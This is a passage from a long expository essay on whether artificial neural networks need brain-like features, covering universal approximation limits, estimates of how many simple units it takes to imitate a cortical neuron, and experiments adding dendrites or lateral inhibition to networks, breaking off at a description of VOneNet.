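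Spikes cause a separate difficulty because fading memory, as these theorems define it, requires the output to vary continuously with the input. A firing rate may do that, but a spike either happens or doesn't, and near the threshold an arbitrarily small change in input can make the difference. A continuous network cannot match such a jump everywhere, but Hornik and colleagues' result for functions with jumps shows that it can be accurate for all but a small fraction of inputs. A network that replaces a spiking neuron may therefore occasionally add or drop a spike.

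### How errors build up in a loop

In a network without loops, small errors pass through a fixed number of stages, and making each subnetwork accurate enough keeps the final error small. In the brain, a neuron's output comes back to it through other neurons. Suppose that each time step adds a fresh error of at most δ and multiplies any existing error by at most L. After n steps the error is at most

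δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With δ = 0.001, the bound stays below 0.01 when L = 0.9, but it reaches about 138 after 100 steps when L = 1.1, which is too large to be useful.

The theorem for dynamical systems, which Funahashi and Nakamura proved in 1993, has the same feature. Trischler and D'Eleuterio (2015), in *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation*, restate it and turn it into a training method. A recurrent network can follow any smooth dynamical system to within ε, as long as the system stays in a bounded region and the time T is finite and chosen in advance. If E is the network's worst error about the system's rate of change, and L now measures how fast nearby states can separate, the error over the whole period is at most

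(2E/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

For L = 1 and T = 10, the bound is about 44,000 times E. To guarantee an error below 0.01, E has to be around two ten-millionths. The theorem still holds, because T is fixed first and adding units can make E as small as necessary, but the number of units needed may be enormous. Trischler and D'Eleuterio found that their trained networks had much smaller errors than the bound, as expected, since the bound describes the worst case.

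Guarantees for unlimited time need an extra condition. *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets* (2020) gives such a guarantee for systems that are stable in a suitable sense. Bishop, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, has a result for systems with random inputs, which are closer to a noisy neuron. Engineers may lose little by requiring stability. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) found that stable recurrent networks often performed as well as unstable ones on benchmark tasks. They also proved that feedforward networks approximate stable recurrent ones well.

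If some brain circuits amplify small differences, no substitute will match them spike for spike for long, and neither would a second copy of the same circuit with slightly different noise. A sensible test would check for the same kinds of activity and behaviour rather than the same spikes. The theorems about trajectories don't directly guarantee such a match, though nothing in them suggests it can't be achieved. The substitution argument therefore holds up reasonably well as a claim about what is possible, at least over limited times. It gives no example of a computation that a neuron can perform but simple units cannot approximate.

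### Size, learning and unfamiliar inputs

Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence" in proving his theorem, and he suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of any definite relation between input and output.

The required size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a lookup table divides each input's range into ten, it needs 100 towers for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs. A neuron with 1,000 synapses and a memory of a tenth of a second, sampled every millisecond, is a function of about 100,000 inputs. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that this exponential growth affects any method that must handle arbitrary continuous functions,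 not just this construction.

The functions that real tasks require and real neurons compute are presumably not arbitrary. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) identified a class of functions that networks can approximate with relatively few units. The class is defined by a number C, which is found by breaking the function into waves, multiplying the strength of each wave by its frequency, and adding up the results. If C is finite, some network with n sigmoidal units has an average squared error of at most (2rC)²/n on a ball of radius r. With r = 1 and C = 10, 40,000 units are enough for an error of 0.01, however many inputs the function has. But C itself can depend on the number of inputs, and for some functions it grows very quickly as inputs are added. The number of units needed to imitate a neuron therefore depends on the kind of function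 the neuron computes and can't be inferred from universality.

Finding the weights is a separate problem. Sutherland notes that fitting even a single ReLU unit to data with the least squared error is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Gradient descent with backpropagation often works very well in practice, but the approximation theorems don't explain why.

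The guarantee also covers only inputs inside the region. The 20 steps that approximate x² between 0 and 1 have all switched on by x = 0.95, so at x = 3 the network still outputs 0.95², about 0.90, instead of 9. Adding more steps between 0 and 1 would never raise the output above 1. Similarly, a subnetwork that reproduces a neuron over its normal range of inputs might produce any output during a seizure, when inputs can fall outside that range.

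### How arrangement changes the size

Two networks made of the same units can differ enormously in the size they need for one job. The standard example uses the tent map,

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

for x between 0 and 1. It climbs from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and comes back down to 0, so t(1/4) = 1/2, t(1/2) = 1 and t(3/4) = 1/2. Its graph has two straight pieces and it takes two units.

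Feeding the output of t back into t gives t(t(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the graph of t(t(x)) is a complete tent over that half. The other half is its mirror image, which makes four pieces in total. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications use 20 units in ten layers and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces.

A network with a single hidden layer adds up its units' outputs. Each relu unit bends the graph at one point, so m units give at most m + 1 pieces, and reproducing the 1,024 pieces takes at least 1,023 units. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, based a proof on the fact that composing functions multiplies the number of pieces, whereas summing them only adds the pieces.

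Allowing some error does not let a small network with one hidden layer match the deep one. Telgarsky considered evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. With 1,024 points, the ten-layer network labels every one correctly. He used a counting argument to show that a network with 100 ReLU units in one hidden layer gets at least a fifth of them wrong. He also noted that a recurrent network can label the points correctly with a few units by reusing them.

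*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) generalised the result to comparisons between deep networks and somewhat shallower ones. For example, one network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 relu units computes a function that no relu network with 20 layers and up to about a million units can match to within an average error of 1/64. The theorem also covers ensembles of decision trees and convolutional networks, which have long been standard for images.

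Depth helps with more than these rapidly oscillating functions of one input. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) uses a function of many inputs that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a network with two hidden layers can approximate this function easily, because the first layer can square the inputs so that their sum gives the squared distance, and the second can then apply a function of that number. A network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) extends this result to the ordinary problem of deciding whether a point lies inside a ball.

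Depth saves units when the function has a structure that repeated composition can exploit, but it does not help with every function. Telgarsky (2016) also proved that when points are labeled at random and greatly outnumber the adjustable weights, a network of a given design will almost certainly mislabel at least a quarter of the points, however it is trained.

The tent map both supports and weakens the case for copying the brain. It undermines the assumption that an engineer can always replace a rich component with a modest number of simple ones, since the wrong arrangement may require exponentially many. But the small network that solves the problem also consists of simple units. It can be small because of the order in which they are connected, and engineers can choose that order without copying a neuron.

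### Why universality cannot settle the dispute

Universality is also very common. Polynomials are universal, by Weierstrass's theorem, but nobody takes that as a reason to build a translator from them. Sutherland notes that decision trees, which classify by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, are universal too, though this is mentioned less often. Networks of spiking units are also universal, because a unit that fires whenever the inputs arriving together reach a threshold is a threshold unit, and Hornik and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Advocates of brain-like designs and advocates of simple units can therefore make the same claim. The useful question, as *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* puts it, is "what's a good way to compute the function".

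How good a network design is depends partly on how many units and how much time and energy it needs, and otherwise on how well it learns from limited data. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that if every possible target function is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on inputs they have not seen. This result is known as the "no free lunch" theorem.

For example, three binary inputs have eight combinations. If a learner sees the correct answers, each 0 or 1, for six of them, the other two answers could still be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, any learner, including a brain, gets one of the two answers right, the same as tossing a coin.

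A learner can do better than a coin flip only if it favours some functions over others before seeing any data. This preference is called its inductive bias, and XOR shows how a design can impose one. Suppose a learner has seen that (0, 0) gives 0 and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1. A single threshold unit that fits these examples must output 1 for (1, 1), because outputting 0 would mean computing XOR, which a single unit cannot do. This limitation lets the unit learn the rule from three examples if the rule is "at least one input is 1", but guarantees a wrong output for (1, 1) if the rule is XOR. The two relu units can represent either rule, so their output for (1, 1) depends on how training sets the weights. More generally, Sutherland notes that a universal family can fit any labelling of any finite set of points. No fixed number of examples can therefore guarantee good predictions unless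 the learner has some reason to prefer certain members of the family.

The no free lunch theorem does not rule out general-purpose learning, because it averages over all conceivable functions, nearly all of which lack the patterns found in the world. It also gives no special standing to the brain. Evolution may well have given brains biases that suit seeing, moving and dealing with other animals. Those biases might help a robot but be useless or harmful in a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can test whether they help by comparing against a matched control. They also need to measure what it takes to replace a neuron, and can start by counting how many simple units are needed to imitate one.

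## How many simple units it takes to imitate one neuron

Researchers cannot yet record every input and output of a living neuron, so they count how many units it takes to imitate a simulated one. Estimates range from a few dozen units to about a thousand. Much of the difference comes from how closely the imitation has to match the neuron and what kind of network is used.

### The neuron as a two-layer network

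Most of this work concerns the pyramidal neuron, the principal cell type of the mammalian forebrain. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated one from the hippocampus with a compartmental model, which divides the cell into short segments and calculates the electrical currents in each. They activated dozens of synapses spread over the dendrites and found that a simple formula predicted how fast the cell fired. The formula is a network with one hidden layer, in which each of several dozen long, thin end branches is a unit. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, then the cell body adds up the branches' outputs and applies a threshold.

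Suppose a branch outputs 0.1 when one of its synapses is active and 0.8 when two are, and the cell fires when the branches' total output reaches 0.5. Two active synapses on the same branch make the cell fire, but two on separate branches produce only 0.2, so the cell does not fire. No single threshold unit can do this. Call the synapses on one branch a and b, and those on the other c and d. The weights of a and b must together reach the threshold, and so must those of c and d, so all four must add up to at least twice the threshold. But the weights of a and c must together fall below the threshold, and so must those of b and d, so the same four weights must also add up to less than twice the threshold.

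Experiments on rat cortex support this picture. In *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004) stimulated pairs of sites on thin dendrites. The combined response to nearby inputs on the same branch followed an S-shaped curve, while responses to inputs that were far apart or on different branches simply added up.

On this account, imitating one neuron takes a few dozen units. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) give a similar estimate of the number of independent branches in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. They report that a simulated human neuron can produce about 25 separate dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. But Poirazi and colleagues limited their claim to the case where neurons communicate by their average firing rate, which is easier to predict than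 the time of each spike.

### XOR in a human dendrite

A single human dendrite may compute functions that a single unit with an S-shaped response curve cannot. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded from dendrites in brain tissue surgically removed from patients with epilepsy. They found a calcium spike that was largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and smaller when the stimulus was stronger. If either of two inputs alone brings the dendrite to its threshold, that input produces a large spike, but both together exceed the threshold and produce a weak one, so the response is close to XOR (one input or the other, but not both).

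The team recorded the spikes in real tissue, but the XOR result came from a model, according to dendrites.gr, the website of Poirazi's laboratory. Even in the model, the XOR-like response occurs only in the dendrite. Shapira and colleagues describe the cell body as closer to OR, because it fires whenever one or more of its dendritic inputs reach threshold. It is also unclear how special the human dendrite is. Matthew Larkum, whose laboratory made the recordings, noted in a news item republished by ECN, a Berlin neuroscience centre, that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, and that information is missing on how they work when the whole brain is active.

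Gidon and colleagues wrote that XOR was conventionally thought to require a multilayered network. That is true for units whose output never falls as their input rises, but the dendrite's output does fall, so it can compute XOR by itself. Two ReLU units and a weighted sum can also compute XOR, so this discovery adds very little to the number of units needed to imitate a neuron.

### Imitating a layer 5 cell to the millisecond

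In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried the much harder task of predicting each output spike to the millisecond. The neuron they set out to imitate was a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the rat's cortex. It had 639 segments, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. Input spikes arrived at random and at constantly changing rates. At its highest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The simulated neuron fired about once a second on average.

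The researchers trained networks with backpropagation to take the recent input spikes and predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what the voltage at its cell body would be. In a trial run, a single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A thorough search of fully connected networks found no good fit for the layer 5 cell, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. Each unit in such a network applies the same weights at every millisecond and combines signals from a short stretch of time, so each further layer draws on a longer stretch of the past. The published paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and adds that the network also did well on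 inputs far outside those it had trained on.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a channel at excitatory synapses that lets more current through when the local voltage is already high. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses, including their recent activity, because the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA current and increased the input to keep the cell firing at about the same rate, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the modified cell as well as the seven-layer network had matched the original. The modified cell still had its full branching shape and its other ion channels, including those that produce calcium spikes, so complicated anatomy alone does not make a neuron hard to imitate.

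Imitating NMDA receptors does not always take a deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues also imitated a single mouse neuron branch with nine NMDA synapses, and four hidden units were enough. One unit responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The network had trained only on random patterns, but it predicted the branch's response to ordered sequences like this with a correlation of 0.99.

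### What "99% accuracy" refers to

Quanta Magazine reported that the deep network reached 99% accuracy at the level of milliseconds. This figure comes from an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to a randomly chosen one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

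This does not mean the network gets 99% of the spikes right. The cell fires in about one millisecond out of a thousand, so a network that never predicted a spike would be correct 99.9% of the time but useless. To turn scores into predicted spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the network raises a false alarm in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms for each real spike. Some of these may be near misses, since a prediction that is one millisecond late also counts as a false alarm. The team therefore also checked how closely the predicted and real spikes lined up in time, and found a sharp peak at zero delay.

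The gap between shallow and deep networks also looks smaller when measured by AUC. For the model neuron with NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9769. This means it ranked a millisecond with a spike below one without a spike in 2.3% of cases, against 0.9% for the seven-layer network. The difference is real, but the claim that a neuron "needs" five to eight layers depends on setting the threshold at an AUC of about 0.991.

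### Where the figure of 1,000 units comes from

Seven layers of 128 units contain 896 units, and five contain 640. Both totals fall within the range of 600 to 900 given in *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, a summary from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where the work was done. Quanta Magazine described networks with up to 256 units per layer and put the total at "about 1,000 artificial neurons" in most cases. *Cortical neurons are well approximated by a deep neural network*, an online comment on the published paper, gives 256 as the best width. At that width, five to eight layers would contain 1,280 to 2,048 units. The figure of 1,000 is therefore an approximate size for a group of networks that happened to work.

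Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, because training might have missed a smaller solution and they had tried only two kinds of network. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller one. London told Quanta Magazine that needing 1,000 units does not make a neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as one unit.

The number of units also doesn't show how many weights each unit has. The network with one hidden layer used the previous 43 milliseconds of input, and each of its 128 units had a separate weight for each of the 1,278 inputs at every millisecond. That is about 55,000 weights per unit (1,278 × 43), and about 7 million across all 128 units.

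### The same neuron with about 5,000 parameters

A network without memory needs so many weights because it has to take in the whole recent past again at every step. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained a network with memory on the same data. Their model, the ELM neuron, keeps a small set of numbers that decay at different speeds. At each millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer reads the current inputs and the stored numbers and proposes a change Δ to each. The stored number m then becomes

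κ·m + λ(1 − κ)·Δ

where λ is a constant that sets how large the updates can be and κ is the fraction of the old value that survives. If the number decays over 25 milliseconds, κ is about 0.96. About 37% of an old value then remains after 25 milliseconds and 2% after 100. One stored number can therefore carry information that a network without memory would have to work out from dozens of past inputs.

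Spieler and colleagues also built a version called Branch-ELM, which sums the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch would, and passes only these sums to the hidden layer. The results for the layer 5 cell follow. LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent network that does not particularly resemble a neuron.

| Imitating network | Adjustable parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
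| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| ELM with one stored number and no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.926 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| ELM | about 53,000 | at least 0.991 |
| LSTM | about 266,000 | at least 0.991 |
| One hidden layer, no memory | about 7 million | 0.977 |
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The smallest successful network has 45 branch sums, 15 stored numbers and, under the model's default rule, 30 hidden units, for a total of 90 elements instead of about 900. Its parameter count fell by a factor of nearly 1,900. A plain unit with the same 1,278 inputs has 1,279 parameters, so imitating this neuron takes about as many parameters as four plain units have.

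The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends on the kind of network used, so the "five to eight layers" are not a property of the cell alone. The temporal convolutional network has to use separate layers, each with its own weights. The ELM neuron has only one hidden layer, but it reuses that layer every millisecond and feeds the result back in. Spread out over 25 milliseconds, it would be a network with 25 hidden layers that all share the same weights.

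The smaller network does need some of the neuron's features to imitate it well. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, the fit became much worse. The network needed between 10 and 20 stored numbers, far more than most simplified neuron models have, and decay times of at least about 25 milliseconds, which is typical of a cortical neuron's membrane. Branch-ELM also did worse when they ignored which synapses were neighbours. The integrate-and-fire result is less reliable, because Spieler and colleagues suspected that the fitted model never reached its firing threshold.

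### Human neurons against rat neurons

Since the size of the imitator depends on its design, the laboratories of Segev and London have turned the method around. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a study that the journal PNAS published in 2026, trained the same three-layer convolutional network on 12 simulated human neurons and 12 simulated rat neurons, and measured how badly it did on each. They convert the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index,

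FCI = log₁₀(1000·(1 − AUC)) / 2

which is 0 at an AUC of 0.999 and 1 at an AUC of 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. Converted back, these are AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network made about twice as many ranking errors on the human cells.

The total surface area of the dendrites explained 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses mattered too, since the gap between the species narrowed when Aizenbud and colleagues gave all the cells rat synapses. Their human synapses had stronger and more sharply voltage-dependent NMDA currents, although they cite conflicting evidence from one study. The comparison is fairer than a count of layers because it uses the same network design to imitate every neuron. But the cells might rank differently if the network had memory.

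The team released its trained networks on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*. One of them imitates a version of the original layer 5 cell with passive dendrites, whose membrane itself has no voltage-dependent channels. Three layers reached an AUC of about 0.997 on this version, well above what seven layers had achieved on the original. The two results are not directly comparable because the cells and the test data both differ, but they show how much the required network size can change when researchers simplify the simulated cell.

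In the university's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence…*, Steigman (2026) describes a single human cortical neuron as having abilities equivalent to those of a deep network, and suggests that such neurons may help explain human cognition and inspire a new generation of AI. These claims go well beyond the study, which measured how hard simulated neurons are to imitate under random input but did not test whether harder-to-imitate neurons make an animal or a machine more intelligent.

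### What the simulated cell leaves out

All of these networks imitate a simulated neuron, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine. She added that real neurons might be even more complex, since the simulation probably misses some of what they do. Beniaguev and colleagues spread synapses evenly over the dendrites and gave each one its own random spikes. In a living brain, related inputs may arrive together, perhaps on the same branch. Such patterns could activate the NMDA receptors more than random input does, or keep the cell within a narrow range where a simpler formula would do.

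It is still unclear how much of its complexity a neuron uses, and ELSC's summary leaves that question to future work. *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint from the Hebrew University, examines what a neuron could do if its inputs suited the task. It reports that harder tasks draw on more of the dendritic nonlinearities and that performance drops markedly without them. This is good evidence that dendrites can do useful computation, but recordings are needed to show whether they do so in an animal. The preprint offers predictions that experimenters could test.

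The simulation also leaves out learning at the synapses and chemical signals such as dopamine, so a network that matches every spike of the simulated cell does not show how the cell would change after an hour of experience. To imitate these changes, researchers would have to add the cell's learning rules and chemical inputs, and nobody knows how many units this would take.

### What each side can conclude

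The difficulty of imitating a neuron does not support Segev's call to replace each simple unit with a small deep network, because a function can be hard to imitate and still be useless as a building block. The scrambling functions that protect stored passwords are short programs that are extremely hard for a network to learn, but nobody expects a network made of them to be better at recognizing images. The replacement also takes much more computation. If each unit becomes 1,000 units, an engineer could instead use the same resources for a plain network 1,000 times as large.

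A neuron is also less flexible than the deep network that imitates it. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, only the synapses can learn, and these correspond to the network's input layer. The later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. An engineer can train all 10 million weights of the convolutional network to produce many different functions, while a neuron with 10,000 synapses has far fewer settings to adjust, unless it can also change the properties of its branches. Spieler and colleagues say the extent of such changes is still debated.

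The ELM neuron gives some support to those who see no need to copy neurons, because it consists of weighted sums, simple nonlinear functions and decaying numbers, all of which run on ordinary hardware. But Spieler and colleagues found this efficient design by borrowing the neuron's leaky memory and branches, and the network got worse without the right branches. Copying some of a neuron's structure clearly helped in imitating one, as one would expect. This leaves open whether the same structure helps with practical tasks.

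Spieler and colleagues tested a single ELM neuron on the Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with very long inputs. With 100,000 to 200,000 parameters, it beat an LSTM of similar size and a larger transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In the hardest task, the network receives an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two dots. The ELM neuron was right 77% of the time, while the transformer and the LSTM failed to learn the task. S4 and Mega, which engineers had designed for long sequences, reached 88% and 98%. They had many layers and about six times as many parameters as the ELM neuron, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the neuron-like features.

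A fair test gives plain units and branched neurons the same number of weights, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) shows how. A layer of eight plain units with eight inputs each has 64 weights. A neuron with four branches needs four times as many weights as a plain unit for the same inputs, so the matching layer has only four neurons with four inputs each (4 neurons × 4 branches × 4 inputs = 64 weights).

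### Why 1,000 units per neuron does not scale up to a brain

The figure of 1,000 units per neuron depends on the model used to imitate the neuron, so estimates for a whole brain vary widely. A human brain has close to 100 billion neurons, so at 1,000 units each, a network as capable as a brain would need 100 trillion units. With the smallest Branch-ELM, the total is 9 trillion elements. Counted in parameters, it falls from 10¹⁸ to about 5 × 10¹⁴. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, concluded more cautiously from the 1,000-unit figure that people had probably underestimated the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks, but this also treats the figure as a fact about neurons.

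The layer 5 pyramidal cell is also not a typical neuron. The human cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, according to Shapira and colleagues, and not all of those are pyramidal. Most of the brain's other neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites, so we shouldn't expect each of them to need seven layers.

Even an exact count for every type of cell would only give the size of a network that reproduces the brain's activity spike by spike. A network needs far fewer units to do the same work. For example, a pocket calculator contains thousands of transistors, and it might take dozens of units to imitate the exact electrical behaviour of one of them. Multiplying the two numbers gives the size of a network that imitates the chip, rather than the number of units a network needs to do addition.

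## Experiments that add one biological feature

The direct way to test whether a biological feature improves a neural network is to add it to an ordinary network and measure the difference. Researchers have done this with dendrites, a model of the visual cortex, brain rhythms and several ways of regulating activity. Most report a gain, but the cause is often unclear.

### What a fair test needs

If a network with dendrites classifies 90% of images correctly and an ordinary network 89%, the dendrites may have helped, but the first network may also have had more weights, more computation, better settings or a lucky start. A matched control is meant to rule out these other explanations. Matching size is hard because two networks can have the same number of units but very different numbers of weights, or the same number of weights but very different amounts of computation. The safest method is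 to train both designs at many sizes and compare their accuracy across the whole range.

Equal tuning matters as much as equal size. Every network has settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. An experimenter who spends a month tuning a new design and an afternoon tuning the old one will probably find the new one better. Both designs should therefore get the same amount of tuning. Giving them the same default settings is not enough, because the defaults may happen to suit one of them better.

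Training also starts from random weights, so the same network scores differently each time it is trained. In one experiment described below, an ordinary network's accuracy on colour photographs had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points over five runs. With that much variation, a one-point gap between two single runs is not evidence of a real difference.

Designers usually add several features at once, and an ablation removes them one at a time to see what each contributed. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, build several biological properties into a single learning rule, which makes it hard to tell what each one does. Ablations can also mislead, because if two components do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both would severely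 hurt performance. It therefore helps to test each component by adding it alone as well.

Even a clean ablation shows only that something in the component was useful. To show that the biological detail matters, the experimenter has to replace the feature with the simplest non-biological substitute that might work as well. For example, random connections could replace a dendritic tree or wiring copied from an animal.

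### Lateral inhibition in AlexNet

One early case has a complete history. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, included a step called local response normalisation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared it to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. It divides each unit's output a by

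(2 + 0.0001·S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squared outputs of the unit and its neighbours, usually five units in all, which look for different patterns at the same place in the image. A unit with an output of 10 and four silent neighbours ends up at about 5.9. If each of the neighbours has an output of 100, it ends up at about 2.6.

Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that local response normalization lowered AlexNet's error on ImageNet by 1.4 percentage points. It also lowered a four-layer network's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 13% to 11%. Two years later, Simonyan and Zisserman tested it in an 11-layer version of their VGG network, where the error on ImageNet was 29.6% without it and 29.7% with it. They concluded that it increased memory use and computing time without reducing error, and left it out of their other networks.

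The first result may still have been correct, because a feature can make up for a weakness in one network that a later network does not have. But image recognition clearly does not need the inhibition.

### Dendrites as sparse wiring

Poirazi's two-layer model of the pyramidal neuron treated each thin branch as a unit. Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) applied the same arrangement to machine learning in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*. They built networks with one hidden layer of "dendrites" and one of "cell bodies". Each dendrite receives 16 pixels of the image and passes its output to a single cell body. Dendrites and cell bodies are both ordinary units, so this is an ordinary network with most of its connections missing. Backpropagation trains it, and a mask keeps the missing connections at zero.

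A dendritic network has far fewer weights than an ordinary network with the same layers. An ordinary network with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and ten outputs has 535,040 weights, not counting biases (784 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 10). The dendritic version has 11,264 (512 × 16 + 512 + 256 × 10), about 2% as many.

The study's 2024 preprint gives the best accuracy each design reached, averaged over five runs. The first four image sets contain greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels.

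| Image set | Ordinary network | Dendrites with 16 pixels each | Dendrites with every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.3% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 91.6% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 83.4% | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 49.1% | 57.0% | 60.1% |

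The dendrites improved accuracy on the grey images by a percentage point or less. Chavlis and Poirazi's larger claim is that dendritic networks with 16 pixels per dendrite could match the ordinary network's best accuracy with between ten and a thousand times fewer weights. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that dendritic networks "outperform" ordinary ones, but they softened this to "match or outperform" in the journal version.

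Chavlis and Poirazi ran better controls than most. When every dendrite received every pixel, the network still overfitted less, meaning it was less prone to fit accidents of the training images, but it no longer needed fewer weights. An ordinary network given the same restricted view of the image became more efficient, but less so than the dendritic one. They also built sparse networks whose internal connections were random instead of tree-like. With the same choice of pixels, the dendritic networks kept a smaller advantage, and some of the random networks came close to them. Most of the saving in weights therefore seems to come from having few connections and looking at small patches of the image, with a modest extra contribution from the tree-like structure.

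A bigger problem is that the baseline is a fully connected network, which is a poor design for images. Engineers have long used convolutional networks instead, which also process small patches but apply the same weights at every position. The four-layer network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained in 2012 correctly classified 87% to 89% of CIFAR-10 images, against 60% for the best dendritic network. Dendrites may have helped on CIFAR-10 mainly because they supplied part of what convolution already provides. Chavlis and Poirazi suggest putting dendritic layers inside convolutional networks and transformers, which would test this.

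The networks were tuned equally only in the weaker sense that they all used the same default learning rate and a fixed number of passes through the data. The ordinary ones overfitted badly. Standard remedies, such as stopping early or randomly switching off units during training, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Applying the mask also added computation at every training step, so having fewer weights did not reduce the work.

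The difference was larger in a harder test, where Chavlis and Poirazi presented Fashion-MNIST one class at a time, so that each update could overwrite what the network had learned about the others. The best dendritic network reached 59.7% accuracy and the ordinary one 28.5%. The results on noisy images are harder to interpret because the paper reports them as an efficiency score, which divides accuracy by a factor that grows with the number of weights and training passes. A smaller network can therefore score higher without being more accurate.

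*Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) reports a similar advantage when one network learns many tasks. The network's dendrites receive a signal identifying the current task and use it to change how strongly each unit responds. This network did far better than an ordinary one with 500,000 more weights, so size alone does not explain the result. But it also allowed only a few units to be active at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the dendrites and how much from the sparse activity.

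Tests of dendritic networks have been slow to move to larger problems. Kubo (2026), in *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation*, combined dendrites with a more biological learning rule but again used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* ties the benefit of dendrites to the physical demands of connecting cells in a crowded brain. Networks running on general-purpose chips do not face these demands in the same way, so this reason for using dendrites may not apply to them.

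### A visual cortex in front of a classifier

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs…*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) built VOneNet by replacing the first stage of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. The model's filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations. It also reproduces two kinds of response that physiologists have found in V1 and adds random noise resembling the variability of real neurons. The researchers then trained the rest of the network as usual.

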